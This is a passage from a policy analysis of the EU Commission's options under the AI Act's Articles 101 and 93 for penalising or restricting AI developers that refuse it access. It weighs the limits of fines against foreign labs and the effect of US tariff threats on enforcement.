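However, the developer has to make that choice before it launches. If it puts a model on the EU market and then refuses the Commission access, the Commission has at least five years to fine the developer, even if the developer withdraws the model.

The fine is least effective against companies with little to lose in Europe. A Chinese laboratory that releases its weights for free might earn almost nothing there and own nothing the EU could seize. The Commission could fine it €15 million and never collect, and Europeans could keep downloading the model.

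The threat of US tariffs gives American developers a different kind of protection. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. Under Article 101 the Commission "may" impose a fine, so it can choose not to if it wants to avoid a trade war. Tariffs would also fall on European carmakers and farmers who have no stake in AI models, and their governments would quickly press the Commission not to impose the fine.

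Such threats have not stopped the Commission so far. It has fined X and Google under its other digital laws, despite the White House's anger. The Google fine was far below the legal maximum, but outsiders can't tell whether fear of tariffs was a reason. It is also unclear how hard this White House would fight for Anthropic, whose models it had shut down.

A company the size of Alphabet could probably tolerate a fine of 11 days' revenue, payable after years of argument, if the alternative were giving officials something it badly wants to keep secret. An order that kept its newest model out of Europe for the first months after launch would hurt more, because rivals would take the customers. The Commission could try to impose such an order through interim measures, or by requiring the developer under Article 93 to restrict or withdraw the model. An order under Article 93 would probably be easier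 to defend in court, because the Act itself grants that power.
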